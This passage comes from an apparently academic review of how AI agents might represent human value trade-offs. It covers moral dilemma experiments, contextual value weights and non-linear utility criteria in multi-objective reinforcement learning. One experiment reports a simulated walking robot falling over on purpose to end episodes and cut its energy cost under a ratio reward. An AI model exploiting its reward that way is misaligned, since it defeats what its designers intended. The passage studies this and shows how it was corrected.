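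*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving each person many versions of one dilemma. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs and kills 4 million of B's civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose a mixture, in which each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers. The researchers asked 1,745 American adults what felt morally right in 21 versions with different numbers.

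An agent with fixed weights would almost never choose a mixture. It should spare every civilian if one civilian's life is worth more than 1.5 soldiers' lives, and no civilians if it is worth less. A mixture is as good as the extremes only if a civilian's life is worth exactly 1.5 soldiers' lives. Yet 71% of participants chose a mixture at least once. These participants compromised often, choosing a mixture in 58% of the versions that offered one.

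To describe the average response, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function:

$$v(c,s)=\alpha^{1/\sigma}\,c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\,s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved, and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how strongly choices respond to changes in the number of soldiers saved per civilian. Its estimated value was about 2, which makes the function roughly $\sqrt{\alpha c}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$. This is still additive, but each further life of either kind adds less than the one before.

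The experiment cannot show whether the two values interact in other ways, because it included neither a third value nor choices between gambles.

Of the participants, 367 (21%) gave the same extreme answer every time. They may have a strict priority, such as never killing civilians. But no version saved more than seven soldiers for each civilian killed, so someone who would kill a civilian only to save at least twenty soldiers would give the same answers as someone who would never kill one.

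The compromises also bear on a dispute about how moral judgement works. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene proposed that an emotional alarm against harming bystanders acts as an absolute demand, which rules out compromise. Greene later replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that his theory still cannot explain why people's compromises are so consistent with each other. A designer who only needs a function that fits people's choices does not need to resolve this dispute.

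### Thresholds, tie-breakers and refusals

People describe their reasoning less smoothly when they have to compare several features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants said which features of a patient matter, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and discussed their reasons. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of dependents and years on the waiting list.

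Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others had heard that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range. An additive function can represent both rules, but a weighted sum of the raw numbers cannot.

Other rules don't fit an additive function so easily. Some participants wanted to use a contested feature, such as dependents, only to break ties. Some ignored small differences even in features they considered important. Rules like these can make preferences circular. Suppose a hospital gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer if the difference is at least two years, and otherwise to whoever has more dependents:

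| Patient | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

Under this rule, a one-year difference doesn't count but a two-year difference does, so B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but the preferences are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

The interviews suggest that people use thresholds and priorities, while the war dilemma suggests that they make smooth trade-offs. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. The war dilemma had only two quantities and usually offered a middle option. A kidney can't be divided, and ignoring some of the six features makes the comparison easier. The interviews also rely on people's own accounts of how they decide, which may be simpler than their actual reasoning, and 20 people are too few to estimate how common each rule is.

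People resist some trade-offs altogether. Psychologists call these taboo trade-offs, a term associated with Philip Tetlock. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (2023) distinguishes trade-offs between ordinary material goods from those that involve health or human life, and cites organ sales as an example that many people find repugnant. According to *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), people resist making some of these comparisons explicitly.

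The war dilemma doesn't contradict this, because it set lives against lives. Someone may accept that exchange and still refuse to set a price on a life. It is also unclear how an agent should interpret a refusal, because it could reflect a strict priority, incomparability, or just a dislike of saying the price aloud. Each would require a different model.

### Relevance, meaning and weight

A situation can affect a person's value system in at least three ways: it can change which values are relevant, what they mean, or how much weight they have. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between a value's interpretation, the means of realising it and its rank among other values. For example, people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and those who agree on that may still disagree about how much to limit free speech to restrict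 it. Fairness may call for reducing different errors in different settings, such as wrongly approved loans in a bank and missed diagnoses in a hospital. An agent should represent changes of interpretation or means in the grounding, and changes of rank in the weights.

The paper is conceptual and reports no data. It also counts the user's culture and experiences as part of a situation, so many of its examples concern differences between people. Support for a contextual value system would have to come from evidence that the same person's priorities change between situations.

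The easiest change to find is in which values are relevant to a situation. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of traffic planning, where security matters and tradition does not. Axies, a method that Enrico Liscio and colleagues published in 2021, identifies the values that apply in a particular context. A small group of experts reads what members of the public have written about an issue and draws up a list of values from it. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the public takes part only passively in this process. A list produced this way can show that different issues call on different values, but not that anyone gives the same value a different weight in two contexts.

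In the kidney interviews, the relevance of one feature sometimes depended on another. Some participants counted dependents only if they were young.

Most of the evidence that a value's meaning changes compares different people, rather than the same person in different situations. For example, the two uHelp communities defined fairness differently. Abia Alonso and colleagues also describe how some people associate security with gun control, and others with owning a gun to defend themselves.

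Surveys in the tradition of Schwartz's theory of basic values ask people how important each value is to them as a guiding principle. Liscio and colleagues report the criticism that such surveys don't tie the answers to any context. In their hypothetical example, somebody ranks freedom above safety in general but reverses the order in a pandemic, which a single general ranking would miss.

Every participant answered the same 21 versions of the war dilemma twice. In one condition, both sides were unwilling, as the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The numbers of deaths were the same in both conditions, yet 78% of participants changed at least some of their answers.

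The table gives the fitted weight on civilians in each condition. It also shows the choice the fitted function implies for the original dilemma, with $\sigma$ rounded to 2.

| Condition | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Both unwilling | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

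The estimates of $\sigma$ barely differed between conditions, so a change in the weight accounts for nearly all of the shift. This is good evidence that an identifiable condition can change how people trade one value against another. The function is curved in all three contexts, so the result is not evidence for a linear rule in each.

One could also describe the shift as a change in what the value means, with its weight fixed. People may have a constant concern for "protecting those who did not consent", and a volunteer's death counts for less on that scale. We can't tell the two descriptions apart from people's answers, because rescaling a value has the same effect as changing its weight. The designer can use either description without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as it accounts for whether the person was willing.

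### When an agent should not copy the switch

If people's answers vary for no good reason, an agent that adapts to every variation will learn their mistakes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much answers vary when nothing relevant changes. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer. In this larger study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy questions, but 86–88% on controversial ones.

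People took longer over their unusual answers, so the changes were not due to haste. The changes were more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many reversals are close calls. If a designer sees one such reversal on a business trip and another on holiday, they do not show that the person has two value systems.

Fitting a model to few answers makes the problem worse. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate linear model to the 60 or so answers each person gave in each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of different people. The researchers also simulated people who followed one fixed list of priorities without error, and even the models fitted to these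 simulated answers agreed on only 89%. So an agent that learns separate weights for each context from a few dozen choices will find differences between contexts even in someone whose priorities never change.

More data doesn't remove every false signal. In one Moral Machine dilemma, more than 99% of 649 participants chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11–26% chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the first result as noise, but an agent that took it literally would learn a bizarre exception to the usual preference for saving humans.

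Random variation cannot easily explain the results of the war dilemma. If willingness matters morally, people should never sacrifice more civilians when the civilians are unwilling than when they are willing, and likewise for soldiers. Among participants who did not give the same extreme answer throughout, 62% never broke this rule in 21 comparisons. Guzmán and colleagues also checked for contradictions within each condition, such as one choice that implies A is better than B and a later one that implies the reverse. When both sides were unwilling, people who compromised had a median of zero contradictions, compared with 61 for simulated people who answered at random. Their priorities differed between conditions but stayed steady within each, as they would under a contextual value system. However, the test for contradictions can't confirm any particular formula, because any well-behaved utility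 function would pass it.

A consistent pattern in how people trade values off can still be a bias. *Robots in the moral loop* lists framing, time pressure and the vividness of the stakes among the things that shift moral judgements. Even if these effects are regular, few people would want an agent to change how it values lives because a question was reworded.

Another of Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up experiments compared people's choices when a pedestrian in the car's path was crossing legally, crossing illegally or crossing where there was no signal. When there was no signal, 44% of participants saved an athletic man, close to the 46% average of the legal and illegal cases. For a large man, the figure was 15%, well below the corresponding average of 27%. The researchers suggest that people give the athlete the benefit of the doubt and assume that the large man is at fault. The effect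 is unlikely to be noise, because they had registered the prediction in advance, but it looks more like prejudice than a value.

An agent therefore needs some evidence that the person regards the condition as a good reason for the change. Most people could defend treating volunteers differently from conscripts, but few would defend treating large men differently from athletes. Liscio and colleagues propose that agents ask people what motivated a specific choice and help them reflect on the answer, a research direction they have not tested. Such questions may also change the preferences they are meant to reveal. Four of the 20 people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews changed their opinions while explaining them, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The researchers interpret the changes as learning, which would make the later answers the better guide, but an agent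 that asked only once would have recorded the earlier ones.

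## Non-linear utility functions in sequential problems

Many of the rules people used in the kidney interviews and the war dilemma don't fit a weighted sum. An agent making a single choice between options with known outcomes can follow such rules easily, by scoring each option with a non-linear utility function and picking the best. Following them is harder when the agent acts step by step under uncertainty. The best policy can depend on whether the agent averages over runs before or after applying the function, and the best next action can depend on what has already happened.

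### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose a home-care robot has three possible policies for a day, and its designer scores each on safety and independence. Policy A does everything for the person and scores (10, 0). Policy B leaves the person alone and scores (0, 10). Policy C helps only with the riskier tasks and scores (4, 4).

No weights make the robot choose C. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, A is worth $10w_1$, B is worth $10w_2$ and C is worth $4w_1+4w_2$. The better of A and B is worth at least their average, $5w_1+5w_2$, which always exceeds the worth of C. Adjusting the weights can therefore only switch the robot between the two extremes, even if the designer wants a moderate one.

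One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, but a fourth policy scoring (3, 3) would not be, because C dominates it. Weighted sums can select only the Pareto-optimal policies on the convex hull, the boundary formed by joining the outermost points with straight lines. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the boundary line from A to B, so no weighted sum can select it. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) calls this limitation a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the line from A to B, and any weight on safety between 0.4 and 0.6 (with the two weights summing to 1) would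 select it.

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the robot should toss a coin each morning to choose between A and B. Its average score is then (5, 5), which is higher than C on both values. Other odds give the other points on the line between A and B, so for any C below that line, some mixture of A and B has a higher average on both values.

But every day the person has either no safety or no independence, so they never live through an average day. The coin toss is better than C only if we judge by the averages.

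### Averages and single runs

The two sides of this dispute correspond to two criteria for judging a policy. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages the totals over runs and then applies the utility function $u$. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the function to each run's totals and then averages the results:

$$\text{SER}=u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big),\qquad \text{ESR}=\mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big]$$

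SER and ESR are always equal if $u$ is a weighted sum. But suppose $u$ is the minimum of the two scores. The coin toss then scores 5 under SER, because its average scores are (5, 5), and 0 under ESR, because its lower score is 0 every day. C scores 4 either way, so the coin toss is better than C under SER but worse under ESR.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale et al., 2024) recommends ESR when the outcome of each run matters and SER when the average over many runs matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) gives an example of each. ESR suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about the result of that treatment rather than the average result of many. SER suits a company whose servers process large numbers of videos a day and which cares about average power consumption and delay.

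Choosing the wrong criterion can hide the effects the utility function was meant to capture. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has contracted to deliver a set amount and can either continue normal operations or try riskier exploration. Its utility is the value of what it mines, minus a penalty and the cost of a damaged reputation if it breaks the contract. Suppose the contract requires 100 units worth 1 each, and the penalty is 20. Normal operations always yield 110 units. Exploration yields 300 units with a probability of 40% and 50 units otherwise, which averages 150.

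Under SER, exploration scores 150, because an average of 150 units satisfies the contract. Under ESR, the company breaks the contract in 60% of runs, so exploration scores $150-0.6(20+h)$, where $h$ is the damage to its reputation. Normal operations are better if $h$ is more than about 47. Since nobody can measure $h$ precisely, Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the best policy for each of several values of $h$ and letting the managers choose among them.

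The better choice also depends on what counts as one run. If the person's welfare depends on totals over two days, alternating A and B gives (10, 10), while two days of C give (8, 8). Alternating is then better even under ESR, because each two-day run includes both A and B. The disagreement about the coin toss is therefore partly about how long a person can go without one of the two values.

At the short end, the agent can apply the utility function to each step's reward and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this the return of scalarised rewards (RSR):

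$$\text{RSR}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\Big]$$

They give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises non-linearly with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash, so each impact must be evaluated separately. RSR is also convenient because it gives one number per step and these numbers can be summed, as ordinary planning requires. But it is wrong when the harm depends on an accumulated total, like the minutes on a bumpy road in the earlier example. It also does not account for balance over time. An hour that scores (1, 0) and an hour that scores (0, 1) each have a minimum of 0, although their total is a balanced (1, 1).

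### The main non-linear forms

Thresholded lexicographic ordering is for values with a minimum acceptable level. The agent first compares options on the most important value, treating any score above the threshold as equal to the threshold, $\min(x_1,\theta)$, and then breaks ties using the next value, $x_2$. If the robot needs a safety score of at least 4, A and C tie on safety and B falls short, so the robot chooses C because it scores higher than A on independence. Several values can have thresholds, and their order can differ between contexts.

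The abrupt cut-off can make learning difficult. In 2021, Vamplew and co-authors tested thresholded agents in small grid worlds where a task conflicted with a safety objective. In one, BreakableBottles, the agent has to deliver bottles without leaving broken ones behind. The thresholded agents could find policies that balanced the two objectives, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of missing the safety threshold was too high.

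Chebyshev distance measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal one. The designer chooses an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, such as (10, 10), and the agent minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max_i\; w_i\,(z_i-x_i)$$

With equal weights, A and B both have a distance of 10 and C has a distance of 6, so C is chosen. This form is attractive because it can select every Pareto-optimal outcome, including those that no weighted sum selects. To select a given Pareto-optimal outcome, the designer sets each weight to 1 divided by that outcome's shortfall on the corresponding value, so that every weighted shortfall equals 1. Any outcome with a smaller distance would have to be better on every value, which is impossible because the chosen outcome is Pareto-optimal.

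Nash welfare multiplies the scores. When outcomes are certain, adding their logarithms gives the same ranking. It is meant to be fair between values or people. A given percentage gain counts the same on every value, so an extra point is worth most where the score is lowest. Changing units does not affect the ranking, because converting hours to minutes multiplies every option's product by 60. The scores must be positive. With negative scores, as in the car example, a trip that took longer and used more fuel would have a higher product.

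The generalised Gini function is the sorting function from the discussion of Harsanyi, with the largest weight on the lowest score:

$$\sum_i w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots,\quad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$$

The function becomes a plain sum when the weights are equal and the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest score, so a designer can choose how much inequality to tolerate. Because the weights are assigned by rank, the effective weight on safety changes when its score overtakes the score for independence. The function therefore resembles a set of switching weights.

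Soft maximin functions are smooth approximations of the minimum. A simple one is $-\sum_i e^{-k x_i}$, where a low score on any value produces a large penalty and gains on an already high score add almost nothing. A larger $k$ brings it closer to the strict minimum. The function has no cut-off, but its rankings depend on the scale of the scores. With $k=1$, C scores far higher than A. If all the scores are divided by 100, C becomes (0.04, 0.04) and A becomes (0.1, 0), and A scores slightly higher. This rescaling would not change any weighted ranking.

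The table applies these functions to the robot's policies, with weights of 2 and 1 for the Gini function and $k=1$ for soft maximin.

| Function | A or B | C | Coin toss, SER | Coin toss, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Chebyshev distance from (10, 10), lower is better | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Nash welfare (product) | 0 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Generalised Gini | 10 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
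| Soft maximin | -1.000 | -0.037 | -0.013 | -1.000 |

All five functions rank C above A and B. They rank the coin toss above C under SER and below C under ESR, so for this problem the choice of criterion makes more difference than the choice of function.

With any of these functions, more of a value is never worse. Vamplew and colleagues also consider functions that fall once the agent has enough, such as $-|\omega-x|$ for a target of $\omega$. With such a function, an agent that gathers resources alongside others would have no reason to take more than it needs. Their broader concern is safety, since an agent that maximises an imperfect reward without limit may cause harmful side effects.

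### Why planning one step at a time fails

Consider a two-step problem in which the agent maximises the expected minimum of its totals (ESR). The first step yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use the same example with 4 in place of 3.

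The agent should pick whichever reward it did not get at the first step. Its totals are then always (3, 3), which are worth 3. But an agent whose choice depends only on the current state can't do this, because it is in the same state at the second step either way. Suppose it picks (3, 0) with probability $q$. If the first step yielded (3, 0), its totals balance with probability $1-q$, and if the first step yielded (0, 3), they balance with probability $q$. Its expected utility is

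$$\tfrac12\cdot 3(1-q)+\tfrac12\cdot 3q=1.5$$

for every $q$, so randomising doesn't help.

The Bellman equation cannot find the better policy either. Planning with it starts from the last step and values each action only by the rewards from there on. The minimums of (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 0, so both actions look worthless, because the calculation leaves out the first reward and the second has value only in combination with it.

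Under SER, in contrast, the agent needs no memory in this problem. An agent that chooses by coin toss at the second step has average totals of (3, 3), which score 3, even though half its runs end at (6, 0) or (0, 6).

### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The standard remedy is to include the accrued reward in the state. For a car, the state would include the current junction and the time spent and fuel burned so far. Two cars at the same junction with different histories are then in different states, so a policy can send them different ways.

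*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the accrued reward changes the best action. An agent that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the two rewards, can choose between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). If it has collected nothing, the products are 9, 16 and 9, so it should choose (4, 4). If it has already collected (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so it should choose (1, 9).

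Some problems don't need the larger state. Vamplew and Foale mention deterministic environments and tasks that give a non-zero reward only on the final step. In both, an agent with a fixed policy has the same accrued reward every time it reaches a given state, so recording that reward adds no information.

In other problems, tracking accumulated rewards increases the number of states considerably. A map with 100 junctions has 100 states, but this rises to 250,000 if the agent also distinguishes 50 levels of time spent and 50 levels of fuel used. When rewards are continuous, there are infinitely many possible totals, so the agent needs an approximation such as a neural network.

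Once the state includes the accrued reward, the designer can turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward. Kim and colleagues do this by paying the agent, at each step, for the change in utility that the step produces. If $\mathbf{R}_t$ is the accrued reward before step $t$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t=u(\mathbf{R}_t+\mathbf{r}_t)-u(\mathbf{R}_t)$$

When these rewards are summed, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the utility of the final totals. Kim and colleagues set the reward for the first step to the full $u(\mathbf{r}_0)$. In the two-step example, a first reward of (3, 0) leaves the minimum at 0, so the agent gets nothing. Choosing (0, 3) next raises the minimum from 0 to 3 and gives a reward of 3, while choosing (3, 0) again gives 0. Because the step rewards are now additive, the Bellman equation works and the agent picks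 the right action.

Kim and colleagues assume a smooth utility function. The minimum is not smooth, but the cancellation works for any function. An earlier method, also correct, gave the whole utility as a reward at the end of the run, so the agent got no feedback during the run about which steps helped. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the new reward is the weighted reward of the step and does not depend on the accrued reward.

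Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for approaching the goal. In ordinary problems, they can design these bonuses so that the best policy is guaranteed not to change. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this guarantee may fail under a non-linear utility function, because the bonuses change the totals used to calculate utility. They suggest treating the bonuses as a separate objective.

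### When the average has to meet a target

Under SER, even an agent that tracks its accrued reward can choose the wrong action, because the best action in one run can depend on how other runs turn out. Ding and colleagues studied this in a small simulated problem called Space Traders. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg, it can take a slow indirect route that always succeeds, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or an instant teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should complete at least 88% of its missions and, subject to that, minimise the average time. This goal is a thresholded lexicographic ordering, and it falls under SER because a success rate is an average over runs.

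The best policy is to fly direct to B and return by the indirect route. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. The reverse order also succeeds 90% of the time, but takes 19.9 units.

An agent that plans one step at a time gets this wrong because it applies the 88% target only to runs that reach planet B and leaves out those that failed on the way. At B, a direct return has a 90% chance of success, which seems to meet the target, so the agent always returns by the faster, direct route. But if it also flew out by the direct route, only 81% of missions would succeed, so it has to fly out by the indirect route.

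Ding and colleagues tested four versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each version 20 times. They also repeated the tests with a learning rate that fell to zero, so that lucky or unlucky outcomes late in training had less influence on the estimates. The table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with the best policy.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
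|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Extra penalty for failed missions | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics about runs that miss the current state | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

With a falling learning rate, the standard method settled on the same wrong policy in all 20 runs. The other methods did much better on the original problem, but the penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues added a state between the outward flight and its possible failure. In another version, they swapped the travel times of the two legs, which made the reverse order best. The method with extra statistics then chose the wrong order in all 20 runs with a falling learning rate, so its success on the original problem was partly luck.

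Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids the mistake, but only tiny problems have few enough policies to compare them all. Space Traders has two states with three actions each, which makes nine policies. Ten states with three actions each would make 59,049.

The tests also show how fragile a hard threshold is. In one run with a constant learning rate, flying direct on both legs succeeded several times in a row. The agent's estimate of this policy's success rate rose above 88%, and the agent temporarily ranked it as the best policy, although the true rate is 81%. With a hard threshold, a small error like this can make a policy that fails the target look better than all the policies that meet it, whereas under a weighted sum it could only make the agent confuse policies of nearly equal worth.

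### Learning balanced policies from recorded data

Kim and colleagues' AETDICE algorithm handles SER, ESR and combinations of the two. It maximises

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the vector of a run's totals. $F$ applies to each run and may produce several utilities, and $G$ combines their averages. If only $F$ is non-linear, this is ESR. If only $G$ is, it is SER.

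The algorithm learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. It handles $F$ by using changes in utility as rewards, as above. For $G$, it optimises how often the agent takes each action in each state, instead of evaluating actions one at a time. Average totals are linear in these frequencies, so if $G$ has diminishing returns, every local optimum is also a global optimum.

In one experiment, a simulated taxi had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The policy trained for ESR served both groups in all 100 episodes, like the robot's policy C. The policy trained for SER served only one group per episode, chosen at random, like the robot's coin toss. When group 1 had received three rides halfway through an episode, the ESR policy moved on to group 2, while the SER policy kept serving group 1.

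A second experiment used a maze with two goals too far apart for the agent to be near both at once. Each score below is an average over three training runs and is comparable only with other scores in the same column. The last column sums the rewards without any non-linear function.

| Policy trained for | ESR score | SER score | Plain sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 6.67 | 8.73 | 165 |
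| SER | 4.06 | 9.74 | 284 |
| Sum with equal weights | 3.64 | 3.81 | 417 |

Each policy did best on the criterion it was trained for. The ESR policy balanced the goals but collected well under half the total reward of the policy trained on the plain sum. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, because rewards near the first goal counted double and the equal-weight policy performed much like one with all its weight on that goal.

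A non-linear function can also reward unintended behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot to maximise a ratio of distance to energy, weighted mostly towards saving energy. The robot often fell over, because a fall ended the episode early and kept its energy use low. Adding a second utility for staying upright, and combining the two with a $G$ that gives more weight to the lower one, prevented the falls.

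AETDICE did not always perform best. In a maze with three goals, a simpler algorithm designed only for ESR scored 7.20 on that criterion, compared with 6.79 for AETDICE. Kim and colleagues also point out that the recorded data must cover many combinations of state and accrued reward. This becomes harder with every added objective, and their experiments had only two or three objectives.

### Rewards after training

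An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, so the designer can remove whatever measures them once its policy is fixed. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on its accrued reward has to keep measuring its rewards for as long as it operates, even if it never learns again, because the accrued reward is part of its state.

This is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the software that computes the rewards is always available. It is harder for physical robots, because researchers who train them to fold clothes or handle fluids sometimes compute the reward with motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras, which few homes have. Even in a home with these sensors, one may fail, and the robot could then no longer follow its policy, even if its own cameras still worked. The requirement seems especially awkward for human values, because if a robot's policy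 depends on how much comfort or independence a person has had today, something must measure both all day.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the reward of each step from the states and the action. This works well for SER, where the agent should track expected rewards anyway when rewards are random. For ESR, it can fail badly. In their version of the two-step example, the first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance, so the model predicts the average, (2, 2). The agent never saw this total in training and cannot tell from it which reward it lacks. It therefore chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2 instead of 4.

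They then add a safe alternative that always ends with totals of (3, 3). An agent that can observe its rewards should decline it, because it can always get 4. An agent that can't observe them should accept it, because 3 is better than an average of 2. Replacing real rewards with predictions after training therefore leaves the agent with the wrong policy. If the rewards will be unavailable later, the designer should train the agent with the predictions from the start.

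### Harms on several timescales

SER evaluates outcomes over many runs, ESR over a single run and RSR over a single step. Mertens and colleagues argue that some decisions involve all three timescales. A worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by a large dose in one day, by the total dose over a month and by the average dose over many months. Similarly, each session of radiotherapy must limit the damage to healthy organs, while the total dose must be high enough to kill the tumour.

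They simulated a company that assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2. Apart from random noise, a worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill. Each worker's utility follows an S-shaped curve that drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around a dose limit of 25 for a day and 400 for a month.

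The agent trained for RSR kept the most skilled worker on the most toxic task. Without noise, that worker's daily dose is 17.5, which is under the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. The agent trained for ESR rotated the workers, which kept everyone's monthly dose near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The agent trained for SER protected the two more skilled workers and exposed the least skilled one much more. An agent trained on the product of all three utilities did this even more often.

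Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company's problem is too hard to solve safely with three workers, and that looking at only one timescale could hide this. But the shape of their utility function also leads the agent to sacrifice one worker. Three workers exactly at the monthly limit score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Two workers far below the limit and one far above it score almost 2. Once a worker is far over the limit, further exposure barely lowers the score, so the agent can score higher by concentrating the harm on one person. Multiplying the utilities for the three timescales doesn't prevent this, because each one is already a sum over the workers.

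The even-handed ESR schedule is therefore surprising, and it may be partly due to the learning algorithm. Mertens and colleagues used a different algorithm for each criterion, ran each only three times, and present the experiment as an illustration. Using the lowest of the three workers' utilities instead of their sum would protect the least skilled worker more directly.

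## Value systems that change with the context

An agent can also keep the weighted sum but let the weights depend on the situation, like the earlier driver who favoured efficiency in open country and sustainability in a dense district. That driver made a separate choice in each place, but a single trip through both is harder to evaluate because the agent has to add scores calculated with different weights.

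### The definition

In their 2025 paper on context, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define a contextual value system as a mapping from contexts to value systems. A context is a set of features that influence what a person prefers, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure. The person has one ranking of the options in each context, and a single function represents all these rankings:

$$A(c,e)=W(c)\cdot G(e)$$

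Here $G(e)$ is the list of option $e$'s scores on each value, and $W(c)$ is the list of weights in context $c$. The grounding $G$ does not depend on the context. In the earlier two-route example, the city centre scores (-1.8, -2.0) on efficiency and sustainability and the highway scores (-2.1, -1.2), whatever the trip is for. With weights of (0.8, 0.2) on a business trip, the centre totals -1.84 and the highway -1.92, so the driver goes through the centre. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) on a leisure trip, the centre totals -1.90 and the highway -1.65, so the driver takes the highway.

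Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require the weights in each context to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to 1, so that no agent opposes a value or ignores all of them. This excludes considerations that count for an act in one situation and against it in another. The torturer's pleasure, for example, would need a negative weight. Osman and d'Inverno allow such cases, since the importance of a value in a context can range from -1 to 1 in their worked example.

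### What does not count as a change of context

Two drivers may have different weights in the same situation, as in the model of a society by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. The formula is then the same, except that the weights depend on the person instead of the context. An agent that serves one driver at a time can look up that driver's weights once and keep them. But in a contextual value system, the same driver has different weights in different contexts, so the agent may have to switch between them during one trip.

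People's values can also change permanently. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that the context can change rapidly while an agent is operating, and separately that people's goals and values change over time, which can leave a previously aligned agent misaligned. When a driver passes through a dense district, the weights change but the driver's contextual value system, the mapping from contexts to weights, stays the same, so the old weights apply again after the district. If the driver has a child and starts to care more about safety everywhere, the old weights are out of date and someone has to replace the mapping.

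A change in what a value means belongs in the grounding, but whether a change affects a value's meaning or only the weights depends on how specific the named values are. Osman and d'Inverno represent each value as a taxonomy, which runs from an abstract concept down to properties that a program can check. The importance of each property depends on the context. In the uHelp community that supports older people, the two properties that express balanced give and take have an importance of 0, and an even division of work among volunteers has 0.9. This is a change in meaning if the named value is "fairness", but only a change in weights if the properties themselves are the named values.

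In some models, "context" means the environment rather than priorities. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) studies agents that must handle many versions of a task, such as driving in different weather and on different road surfaces. The context determines how the environment behaves and which rewards it yields, and it stays constant throughout an episode. The user's weights do not depend on it. In a contextual value system, by contrast, the weights can change partway through a trip even though the roads stay the same.

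### Which conditions are usable

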